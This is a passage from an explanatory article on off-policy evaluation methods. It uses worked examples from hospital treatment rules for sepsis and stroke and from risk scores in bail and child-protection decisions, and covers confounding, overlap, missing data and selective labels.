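Here q and p are the true values. In the example, the doubly robust error is 0.4 × (−0.10) × (−0.25) = 0.01, or one percentage point, compared with four points for outcome modelling and three for weighting. The doubly robust error isn't always smaller, though. If the analyst put the treatment rate at 30%, the doubly robust estimate would be 21%, which is further from the true value than the outcome model's 11%. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020) also warns that the method is error-prone when both models are wrong.

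Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimators on nine public classification datasets. They treated each label as an action and knew the result of every action, but revealed only the result of one randomly chosen action per case. Outcome modelling had by far the largest bias. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator had essentially none, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the weighting estimates. Because the actions were chosen at random, their probabilities were known exactly, which is rarely true of hospital records.

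### Sequences of decisions

Doctors often make several treatment decisions for the same patient. Treatment on Monday affects the patient's condition on Tuesday, which affects whether the doctor treats again. The patient's condition on Tuesday is a confounder for Tuesday's treatment and a mediator of Monday's, so both adjusting for it and ignoring it give wrong estimates.

*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) illustrates this with 15,000 imaginary patients whose potential outcomes are all known. There are two treatment decisions, with a health condition measured in between. The risk of a bad outcome is 66% if nobody receives treatment and 48% if everyone receives it both times. But a raw comparison gives 39% for patients never treated and 51% for those treated twice, which makes treatment look harmful. Adjusting for the condition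 as if it had been present from the start gives 59% for both, so treatment appears to have no effect.

The sequential g-formula gives the right answer by using the distribution of the condition that each first treatment would produce:

P(Y = 1 under a₁, a₂) = Σ P(Y = 1 | a₁, l, a₂) P(l | a₁), summed over l

Here l is the value of the intermediate condition. The first treatment reduces the share of patients with the condition from 60% to 20%. The risk is therefore 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48% with treatment both times, and 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% with no treatment. The formula requires no unmeasured confounding at each decision, given the patient's history up to that point.

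It is difficult to predict how every laboratory value will develop over many decisions. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced fitted Q-evaluation, which avoids this by predicting only the eventual outcome. Suppose the invented hospital decides on treatment on two successive days, nobody dies before the second decision, and the death rates in the table apply to second-day severity and treatment. The new rule treats whoever is severe that day.

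1. Estimate the death risk for each second-day condition and action. This is 30% for treated severe patients, 50% for untreated severe patients and 5% for mild patients.
2. Label each first-day record with the risk the patient would face under the new rule from the second day on. A patient who was severe on the second day gets 30%, whether or not doctors actually treated her, because the rule would have. A patient who was mild gets 5%.
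3. Fit a model that predicts these labels from first-day condition and action. If 40% of severe patients treated on the first day are still severe on the second, their labels average 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. If 80% of untreated severe patients are still severe, theirs average 25%. If 10% of mild patients become severe, theirs average 7.5%.
4. Average the predictions for the actions the rule would take on the first day: 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 7.5% = 10.5%.

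For longer sequences the labels take the general form

y = c + γ Q(x′, π(x′))

where c is the immediate cost, x′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later costs, and Q is the model from the previous round. Le and colleagues repeat the regression for a fixed number of rounds, each of which is an ordinary prediction problem. But an error in one round affects the labels in the next. The method also assumes that the recorded state contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

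The weight for a sequence of decisions is the product of the weights for each decision, so the estimate for a long sequence can depend on very few patients. On any one day, 78% of patients in the invented hospital receive the care the new rule would give. If each patient's severity were drawn independently every day, about 83 of 1,000 patients would match the rule for ten days in a row, and about seven would match it for twenty. Those seven would have an average weight of about 144, so one more death among them would raise the estimated death rate by around 14 percentage points. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance easily grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

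One remedy is to weight each intermediate outcome only by the decisions that came before it. This doesn't help when the only outcome is death at the end. Another is to divide by the average weight, which introduces some bias but reduces the variance. Jiang and Li's own remedy applies the doubly robust correction at every step, working backwards from the end:

Eₜ = v̂(sₜ) + ρₜ (rₜ + γEₜ₊₁ − q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

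Here sₜ, aₜ and rₜ are the state, action and outcome at step t. The weight ρₜ is the action's probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one, and v̂ is the predicted value of following the new rule from that state. The estimate is unbiased if the old probabilities are known, and a good outcome model makes it more precise. But even a perfect outcome model can leave a large variance if patients' conditions change unpredictably. Jiang and Li add that analysts shouldn't evaluate a rule on the same records they used to design it.

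### When the records omit a cause

Suppose that some of the severe patients are frail, that the records don't show this, and that doctors often withhold treatment from frail patients because of its side effects. Suppose also that the treatment doesn't work.

| Severe patients | Treated | Untreated | Death rate with or without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 75 | 75 | 60% |
| Not frail | 225 | 25 | 20% |

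Of the 300 treated patients, 90 die: 45 frail patients and 45 others. Of the 100 untreated patients, 50 die: 45 frail patients and 5 others. These are the same numbers as in the original records, but the new rule would now leave the death rate at 17%.

All three estimators still give 15%. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, advises researchers to report several estimators along with the effective sample size, but warns them not to ignore the estimators' shared assumptions just because the results agree. The review describes this kind of confounding as the core problem in intensive-care data, where the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the records only partly capture.

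The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced, measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for an entire observed effect. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for a risk ratio RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value formula uses the inverse of any risk ratio below 1. For severe patients, the risk ratio is 30%/50% = 0.6, so the inverse is 1.67 and the E-value is 1.67 + √(1.67 × 0.67) = 2.72. A hidden factor could explain away the effect only if it were strongly enough associated with both treatment and death, and a risk ratio of 2.72 for each would be just enough. Frailty could explain away the effect because it is three times as common among untreated severe patients as among treated ones and triples the risk of death.

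This calculation ignores sampling error. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* therefore gives more weight to the E-value of the confidence limit closest to no effect. In the example, this limit is a risk ratio of 0.78, which gives an E-value of only 1.89.

Recorded severity easily exceeds the E-value of 2.72. Severe patients make up 71% of the treated and 17% of the untreated, a ratio of 4.1, and without treatment they die ten times as often as mild patients. A hidden factor much weaker than severity could therefore erase the effect. The E-value doesn't show whether such a factor exists, or estimate how many patients would die under the new rule if it did.

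Sensitivity bounds do provide such an estimate. In one common version, the analyst assumes that unrecorded factors change a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor Γ, compared with the odds for patients with the same recorded features. Of the 780 patients whose care already matches the new rule, 114 died, and no assumption about confounding can change that number. The only question is how the other 220 would have fared. Without hidden confounding, the estimate is 36 deaths: 30% of the 100 severe patients and 5% of the 120 mild ones. For values of Γ up to about 2.3, the worst case multiplies this number by Γ and the best case divides it by Γ:

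(114 + 36/Γ) / 1,000 ≤ V(π) ≤ (114 + 36Γ) / 1,000

With Γ = 2, the death rate is between 13.2% and 18.6%, so the rule could be better or worse than current practice. The upper bound stays below 17% only if Γ is less than 1.56.

But the analyst can't determine from the records which Γ to choose. In the example, doctors treated half of the frail severe patients, so their odds of treatment were 1, compared with 3 for severe patients overall. Frailty therefore changes the odds by a factor of 3. An analyst who assumed that Γ was at most 1.5 would get a range of 13.8% to 16.8% and conclude that the rule saves lives, when it actually has no effect.

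### When nobody received the action

Suppose that, in the version where the treatment works, doctors had treated all 400 severe patients, and the hospital now wants to evaluate a rule that treats nobody. Half of the severe patients would die under this rule, so the true death rate would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%. The records contain no untreated severe patients, so overlap fails.

Most software will still produce an estimate. An outcome model that assumes the treatment has the same effect on everyone will estimate from the mild patients that the treatment has no effect. It will then predict that 30% of severe patients would die untreated, which gives an overall death rate of 15%. The doubly robust estimate is also 15%, because the records contain no untreated severe patients with which to correct the model. Weighting counts no deaths among untreated severe patients, because there are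 none in the records, and gives 3%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients gives 5%.

All 480 untreated mild patients have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 480 and doesn't reveal the problem. Without further assumptions, the death rate could be anything from 3%, if no severe patient would die untreated, to 43%, if all of them would. Court records can have the same problem if judges always detained a certain kind of defendant.

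Weak overlap causes a different problem. If doctors had left four of the 400 severe patients untreated, each would have a weight of 100. The estimate would be 23% if two of the four died and 33% if three did. Here the low effective sample size, about 25, does reveal the problem. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* describes a common fix, setting a lower limit on the estimated probabilities. A limit of 5% reduces the four weights to 20, and the estimate with two deaths becomes 7%. The limit makes the estimate less erratic but much too low, because the four patients then represent only 80 of the 400 severe patients.

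### Missing outcomes and reduced data

The example so far assumes that the hospital knows which patients died. Suppose it loses track of 60 treated severe patients who recovered and left early. The death rate among the remaining 240 is 90/240 = 37.5%, and the estimate for the original rule, which treats only severe patients, rises from 15% to 18%. The current death rate is 17%, so the rule now appears to increase deaths when it would actually reduce them.

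*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that analysts can safely use only the complete records if the observed data fully explain which records are incomplete. If missingness also depends on the unseen outcome, as it does here, the estimate can be biased. In a simulation with 500 patients, the 95% intervals from complete records contained the true value 90% of the time. With 1,000 patients, this fell to 82% because the intervals were narrower but still centered on biased estimates.

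Wang and colleagues' correction gives more weight to observed records that resemble the missing ones, and it raised the figure for 1,000 patients to about 94%. It requires a "shadow variable", which is related to the outcome but, once the outcome is known, is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. For sepsis patients in intensive care, about 72% of whom had incomplete records, they used an earlier score of the patient's consciousness. The correction changed the estimates only slightly, but it made a larger difference when they artificially removed data from 4,490 complete records. The estimated value of the doctors' own treatment, where higher is better, was 1.08 with all the data, 0.50 with only the remaining records and 0.99 with the correction. The observed data can't show which kind of missingness is present, so people who know how the hospital works have to judge that.

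*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses the patient's next recorded state as the shadow variable. From the records with known outcomes, the method learns a function of the state, action and next state that matches the outcome on average. It then fills in the missing outcomes with this function and runs fitted Q-evaluation. In a test on 13,943 sepsis patients with between 20% and 80% of the outcomes hidden, its estimate stayed closest to the one from the full data. The test was favourable because the outcome was the change in an organ-failure score that is also part of the recorded state. Answers to a quality-of-life questionnaire would be much harder to reconstruct from the next day's blood tests.

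Data can also lose information when an institution prepares it for release. Suppose the invented hospital removes severity to protect privacy but publishes its treatment rates of 75% and 20%. An outside analyst sees 96 deaths among treated patients and 74 among untreated patients. If all 96 were severe patients and all 74 were mild, the death rate under the new rule would be 22%. If all 96 were mild and all 74 were severe, it would be zero.

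*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves when a release avoids this problem. The release can make two patients indistinguishable if and only if each action's probability under the new rule, divided by its probability under the old one, is the same for both patients. The hospital could therefore drop exact age if neither the doctors' decisions nor the new rule depended on it once severity was known. But a different rule might require different information, so the hospital needs to know which rules people will want to evaluate.

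Recording the quantity that a new rule uses can be more helpful than collecting more detailed data. Lee and colleagues examined 6,590 time points from HeartSteps, a study of phone messages that encourage physical activity. A later version of the study used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When they grouped the step counts into five-minute blocks, they couldn't tell at 6% to 7% of the time points whether the person was below the threshold. With 30-minute blocks, this rose to between 33% and 51%, depending on where the blocks started. Adding one number, the total for the previous 40 minutes, resolved every case.

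## Simulating treatment rules in hospitals

Several research groups have used off-policy evaluation to argue that treatment rules learned from hospital records would treat patients better than their doctors did. Most of these rules come from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns which action in each situation leads to the highest total reward. These studies use records of past decisions both to learn the rule and to estimate its value.

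### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the doses vary widely. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system to choose the doses.

Komorowski and colleagues started with 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps. The patient's state at each step summarised 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and existing illnesses. The action was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with five levels of each. They rewarded survival to 90 days and penalised death, on a scale from −100 to +100. The algorithm then found the action with the highest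 expected reward in each state. They built 500 versions of this treatment rule, kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician using inverse probability weighting, dividing by the sum of the weights. The median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. If survival counts as +100 and death as −100, with no discount for later outcomes, these values correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. The conversion is rough, since 16.4% of the test patients actually died in hospital. But a rule that more than halved deaths would be extraordinary for a disease in which, they note, 10 to 15 years of trying to develop new treatments had failed.

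The trade press report *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* went further, stating that the system's decision matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. Hospital records can't establish that for individual decisions.

The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients actually received. Under its rule, patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in the test records. Komorowski and colleagues also found that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. This is limited evidence that the recommended doses were better, because a patient who needed far more vasopressor than the system suggested may have been sicker in ways the 48 variables didn't capture, and so more likely to die whichever dose was better.

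In 2019 Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two of his co-authors on the AI Clinician, published guidelines for evaluating this kind of work. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) summarises the guidelines as seven pitfalls, including choosing an unsuitable estimator and doing too little to analyse confounding. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) cites their further warning that a learned rule shouldn't rely on actions doctors never took in similar patients. Also in 2019, Jeter and colleagues objected that four-hour steps may miss rapid changes in a patient's condition.

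Komorowski and colleagues had themselves called for prospective trials and acknowledged that the system had some laboratory results earlier than a doctor would have.

### A gain that came from prognosis

Rhee's own study, from August 2026, shows how an apparently strong result can disappear. It concerns drugs that prevent further clots after an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery). Its registry covers 129,033 admissions to 20 South Korean hospitals. Rhee used the 44,894 patients who were admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018 and whose disability after three months was known.

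There were six possible treatments. Most patients (58.9%) received two antiplatelet drugs. The others received an anticoagulant with a statin (16.2%), an antiplatelet with a statin (15.1%), none of these drugs (5.6%), an anticoagulant alone (2.5%) or a single antiplatelet (1.7%). The learned rule chose a treatment twice, in the acute phase and at discharge.

Weighting was useless for evaluating the rule because the effective sample size was 94 patients out of 44,894 and the largest weight was almost a quadrillion. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards from the last decision to predict outcomes. Across about 450 training runs, the learning algorithm's own predictions of how well its rule would do were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. These predictions are commonly used as a shortcut for evaluating rules.

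Rhee first trained five families of algorithm with the same reward. None produced evidence of an improvement over the doctors, and one did worse. But the choice of reward had a large effect. Rhee tried 14 reward designs, and the table shows the results for six of them, all with the same algorithm.

| Reward based on | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 | 4.70 |
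| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 | 18.37 |
| Disability at three months, minus predicted disability | +0.0033 | 0.132 | 3.50 |
| Disability and early worsening, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 | 2.65 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 | 11.44 |
| Disability at one year, minus predicted disability | −0.0004 | 0.843 | none |

The disability scale runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death, and the rewards divide it by six. A gain of 0.0101 is therefore about 0.06 points on the scale, while the smallest difference that matters clinically is one point. Even so, a researcher who stopped at the second row could have reported a highly statistically significant improvement.

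Rhee didn't stop there. A separate model predicted each patient's disability from 743 characteristics that didn't include treatment, and it explained 70% of the variation. The new reward counted only how much better or worse the patient did than predicted:

r = −(Y − f̂(X)) / 6

Here Y is the patient's disability score and f̂(X) is the prediction. After a similar correction to the penalty for early worsening, the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

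Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all stroke patients have mild strokes and end up with a disability score of 1, and the other half have severe strokes and end up with a score of 4, whichever drug they take. Doctors give drug A to 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones, and drug B to everyone else. Patients on drug A average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, while the average for all patients is 2.5. An estimator that doesn't separate severity from treatment will estimate that giving everyone drug A lowers the average score by 0.9 points. If the reward is instead the difference between actual and predicted scores, every patient's reward is zero and the apparent gain disappears.

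An estimator that adjusted perfectly for severity would show no gain with either reward. Subtracting a prediction based only on the patient's condition before treatment changes the value of every rule by the same amount, so it can't change the difference between two rules. The drop in Rhee's estimate therefore suggests that fitted Q-evaluation hadn't fully adjusted for severity, even though the registry records it. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the corrected three-month reward also leaves out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. The one-year comparison doesn't have this complication, and its entire gain disappeared.

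This also explains why the E-value gave no warning. It covers only unrecorded factors, and here the trouble came from a recorded one.

The figure of 18.37 is also misleading because of how Rhee calculated it. An E-value is ordinarily calculated from a risk ratio, but Rhee's outcome didn't provide one, so Rhee divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential. A tiny gain can therefore have a huge E-value if the estimate is precise. The result ranges from 18 to 302, depending on how many of the 15 overlapping training runs count as independent. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard. The p-values have a similar weakness, since they are calculated as if all 15 runs were independent.

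Rhee also corrected one part of the reward at a time. Removing prognosis from the three-month outcome alone lowered the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065, which would make the learned rule significantly worse than the doctors. This change was 218.6% of the net drop, because also correcting the early-worsening penalty raised the estimate to +0.0025. A hospital shouldn't change its prescribing based on an estimate that can be positive, negative or close to zero depending on the reward.

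Two analyses without reinforcement learning also found little or no benefit. One compared predicted outcomes for patients with and without a statin. Its estimated effect shrank by 75% after Rhee removed the influence of prognosis, and by 90% among patients who had a realistic chance of either treatment. The other measured second strokes, which these drugs are mainly meant to prevent. None of the three treatment comparisons showed a significant reduction in ischaemic strokes.

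The study covers one registry of specialist hospitals that already followed guidelines closely, so there was little room for improvement. Rhee estimates that the correction may remove up to 27% of the real effect of treatment. Allowing for this raises the gain only from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, but Rhee can't rule out small benefits that would matter across a whole population. 98.3% of the recorded features were the same at both decisions, so the data were a poor test of a method designed for changing conditions. Rhee, the sole author, works for a medical AI company.

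### Copying decisions to stop treatment

Rhee's correction addresses how sick patients were before treatment, but intensive care records can also mislead when they omit why treatment ended. Doctors usually increase vasopressors when a patient with sepsis gets worse, but withdraw them when the goal of care changes from survival to comfort. The records then show a falling dose in a very sick patient, but not the reason for it. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, call this the palliative confounder.

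They tested two models trained on the database that Komorowski and colleagues used. One, the Medical Decision Transformer, learns to reproduce doctors' doses from a patient's history, including earlier doses. The other, their own model, doesn't see earlier doses and gives less weight to the most common treatment decisions.

The main test varied lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise as shock gets worse. Guidelines recommend using lactate levels to guide treatment. Ren and Liao set every test patient's lactate to each of 15 levels, left the other variables unchanged, and recorded how much treatment the models recommended. At moderate to high lactate, the Medical Decision Transformer recommended about 15% less treatment than at the lowest level. Their own model's recommendations rose steadily with lactate, by about 10% in total.

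The first model scored better than the second on standard measures. Its error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742, and its value under fitted Q-evaluation was slightly higher, at 65.3 compared with 63.4. Neither measure showed that the first model reduced treatment when it should have increased it.

In another test, Ren and Liao either lowered blood pressure alone or also raised heart rate and lactate. The Medical Decision Transformer responded almost identically in both cases. On a newer version of the database, it recommended less vasopressor when all three signs worsened than when only blood pressure did.

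These tests explain how the models behave, but not what happens to patients. They show that one model responds to lactate in a dangerous way. Ren and Liao's explanation that the model learned this from palliative care is plausible, but confirming it would require records of when doctors switched to comfort care. Changing lactate alone can also create combinations of values that no real patient has, as marginal SHAP does. A model passes these tests by agreeing with medical guidelines, so the tests can't identify a rule that improves on the guidelines.

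The palliative confounder could have the opposite effect on a rule that learns from patient deaths instead of imitating doctors. If most patients die after doctors withdraw vasopressors, low doses will appear more deadly than high doses. That might be one reason the AI Clinician favoured more vasopressor, though testing this would also require records of comfort-care decisions.

### Putting treatment in the wrong time step

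Dividing a record into four-hour steps can put cause and effect in the wrong order. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at noon, she receives a vasopressor at 12:30, and her blood pressure is normal from 1 p.m. onwards. Her average blood pressure from noon to 4 p.m. will be close to normal. If an analyst pairs this average with the treatment from the same four hours, the doctor will appear to have given a vasopressor to a patient who didn't need one.

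Sun and Tang avoid this by pairing the patient's state in one step with the treatment in the next. Tang also worked on *Off by a beat* (2026), a study of such misalignment in sepsis rules. Lee and colleagues cite that study.

The length of the time step also matters. Lu and colleagues found that shortening the steps from four hours to one substantially changed a learned sepsis rule. Sun and Tang later compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays, and tested every rule on data divided into steps of each length.

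In one version of Sun and Tang's experiment, the rules from one-hour and two-hour steps were the most reliable. On one-hour test data, their estimated values were 95.8 and 96.3, compared with 94.1 for the doctors and 93.3 for the eight-hour rule. But when they used a neural network to model the doctors' behaviour during training, the eight-hour rule scored 96.4 and the two-hour rule 93.8.

None of these differences is reliable. In the first version, the effective sample size on one-hour data never exceeded 50, out of roughly 2,750 test patients, and three of the four confidence intervals included the doctors' value. Shorter time steps describe a patient's condition more accurately but require more decisions, which makes the weights more variable. On eight-hour data, the effective sample size was above 300.

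Fixed steps of any length are also a problem because doctors make decisions at irregular intervals. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a simulated trial of rules trained on data converted to a regular schedule. Such rules can work well on that schedule but adapt poorly to any other. Standard evaluation doesn't detect this weakness if the test records follow the same artificial schedule. The study recommends keeping the natural intervals between decisions.

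### When to start vasopressin

The most favourable recent evidence concerns a much simpler choice. Patients in septic shock, a form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start it.

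Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours after the onset of shock, the rule determined whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. They then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

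The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The weighted estimate of expected reward was 31 points higher for the rule than for the doctors' decisions (95% interval, 15 to 52).

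A separate analysis compared deaths between patients whose care matched the rule and those whose care didn't, with weights to adjust for the recorded reasons for treatment. The odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.91. About 41% of the external patients died, and an odds ratio of 0.81 would correspond to a drop from that rate to roughly 36%.

This is better evidence than there was for the AI Clinician. The analysis of deaths doesn't depend on the design of the reward, so prognosis can't affect the result through the reward as it did in the stroke study. Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked for hidden confounding. For example, they looked for an effect of following the rule on whether a death fell in an odd or even hour, which no treatment should influence. They also treated starting vasopressin two hours after onset in every patient as an exposure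 that should have no effect, but this check is harder to interpret because early vasopressin might really help.

The main weakness is that the rule would give vasopressin to almost three times as many patients as doctors did. Its estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on patients whom doctors chose not to give the drug, possibly for reasons missing from the records. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control. If doctors also avoided starting vasopressin in patients who were moving to comfort care, those patients' deaths would make the rule look better than it is.

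Randomised trials give only modest support. The Bottom Line's review of the study, *OVISS*, notes that earlier trials of vasopressin in sepsis didn't show a significant reduction in deaths. *ABC'S of AI* (2026) cites a pooled risk ratio of 0.95 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04) and advises caution because the benefit in the vasopressin study is larger than expected. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a fall from 41% to 36% is a risk ratio of about 0.88, just inside the interval. Most of the argument is also now about timing rather than whether to use the drug.

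Some trial evidence supports starting vasopressin early. In the Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial, 26.5% of patients with less severe shock died within 28 days if they received vasopressin, compared with 35.7% of those who didn't. *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* reports this result and says that further trials need to confirm it. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a commentary from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, draws on a 2025 observational study to argue that the severity of shock matters more than any time cutoff, but accepts that starting early may be reasonable for some patients.

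Even if starting vasopressin earlier saves lives, the benefit may not come from the learned rule. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, points out that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. A simple instruction to start the drug sooner might achieve the same benefit.

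*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes an ongoing randomised trial of an instruction of this kind. The 13 participating hospitals, in Utah and Idaho, switch between two strategies. One recommends starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other recommends starting it at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Doctors can depart from the assigned strategy, so the trial will measure the effect of recommending a threshold, which may be smaller than the effect of always following it.

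HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the learned rule's developers plan to use it in real clinical settings. VASSPR can't show whether they should, because neither of its strategies uses the rule. If the lower threshold reduces deaths, hospitals could adopt it without any model, and the learned rule would be worth using only if it did better than that threshold.

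## Simulating changes to risk scores in courts and child protection

If a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether he would have missed his court date or committed a crime while free. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Hospitals, by contrast, usually find out whether a patient survived, whichever treatment the doctors chose. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict, and that the same happens wherever an agency screens people in or out.

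*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes the recorded outcome as

Y = D × Y*

where D is 1 if the judge released the defendant and Y* is 1 if he would commit misconduct when released. A detained defendant therefore has a zero in the records, just like someone who was released and behaved well.

A model trained only on released defendants can still underestimate risk. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with long criminal records and releases the 40 who have steady jobs, which the court's database doesn't show. Eight of them (20%) miss court. If 30 of the 60 detained defendants would also have missed court, the risk for the whole group is 38%. The model will estimate 20%, and if the court relied on that estimate to release everyone with a long record, almost twice as many people would miss court as it expected. *Learning under selective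 labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model estimates risk only among people whom a human has already selected.

### Counting who a new rule would reclassify

The simplest simulations count the decisions each rule would produce, without estimating outcomes. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues applied a risk score to more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. The score used nine factors, such as age, prior convictions and open cases, to sort people into five categories by their risk of a new arrest within two years. The score was a research tool that no court used. The researchers then counted how many people the courts would have detained under different rules.

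| Rule | Share detained |
|---|---|
| Actual decisions in 2015 | about 27% |
| Detain only the highest risk category | 18% |
| Detain the top two categories, but only for violent felonies or domestic violence | 13% |

The last rule would also have nearly eliminated the differences in detention rates between racial groups. These counts require few assumptions because anyone can apply a rule to old records. They do assume that judges would follow the rule exactly, and they don't measure how many of the extra people released would miss court or commit a crime.

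Picard and colleagues also report false positive rates, the share of people with no new arrest whom each rule would have detained. These are harder to interpret because people in jail have little opportunity to get arrested, and the study didn't adjust for time in detention. A man who spent months in jail and had no new arrest counts as a false positive even if he would have committed a crime when free. Only 36% of the people with a new arrest were arrested before their case ended, so data on most of them can't be used to determine what a pretrial decision would have prevented.

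The reported false positive rate of 14% for white defendants under the last rule also seems to be wrong, because only 10% of white defendants with no new arrest were in the top two risk categories to begin with.

### How differences between judges reveal missing outcomes

Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, for example by shift. Some judges release more people than others, and the more lenient judges' records show what happens after the release of defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. In this invented court, each judge sees 1,000 similar defendants.

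| Invented judges | Released | Misconduct | Rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Middle | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| Lenient | 900 | 117 | 13% |

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used such differences to compare an algorithm with judges. One way is to start with the 900 people the lenient judge released and let the algorithm detain the 300 with the highest scores. The court knows how the other 600 behaved. If 42 of them committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 7%, compared with 10% for the strict judge, who also released 600. This calculation uses only known outcomes, but it can't evaluate a rule that would release people the lenient judge detained.

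Extrapolation can fill that gap. The misconduct rate in the table rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate. Extending this line to a release rate of 100% gives a misconduct rate of 14%, or 140 people. The strict judge released 60 of them, so the other 80 must be among the 400 he detained, a rate of 20%. This estimate is correct only if the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judge's release rate.

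Another approach fills in missing outcomes where decision makers agree. If almost every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, the analyst assumes that such defendants would have committed misconduct if released. This could be reasonable for obvious cases, but if judges share a mistaken belief, the data would record it as an outcome. Judges may also agree because the law limits their choice. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* notes that New Hampshire defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, but their ineligibility doesn't show that they would miss court.

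### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges received risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people overall, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues found the score cutoff that would release the same share of defendants as each judge did. They then compared misconduct rates among the people released:

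ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

The algorithm would release some people whom judges detained, so its misconduct rate has to be extrapolated. Suppose that in the invented court, 800 of every 1,000 defendants score below some cutoff, and extrapolating across judges for this group alone gives a misconduct rate of 11%. The middle judge also releases 800 people but has a misconduct rate of 12%, so her ΔM is one percentage point.

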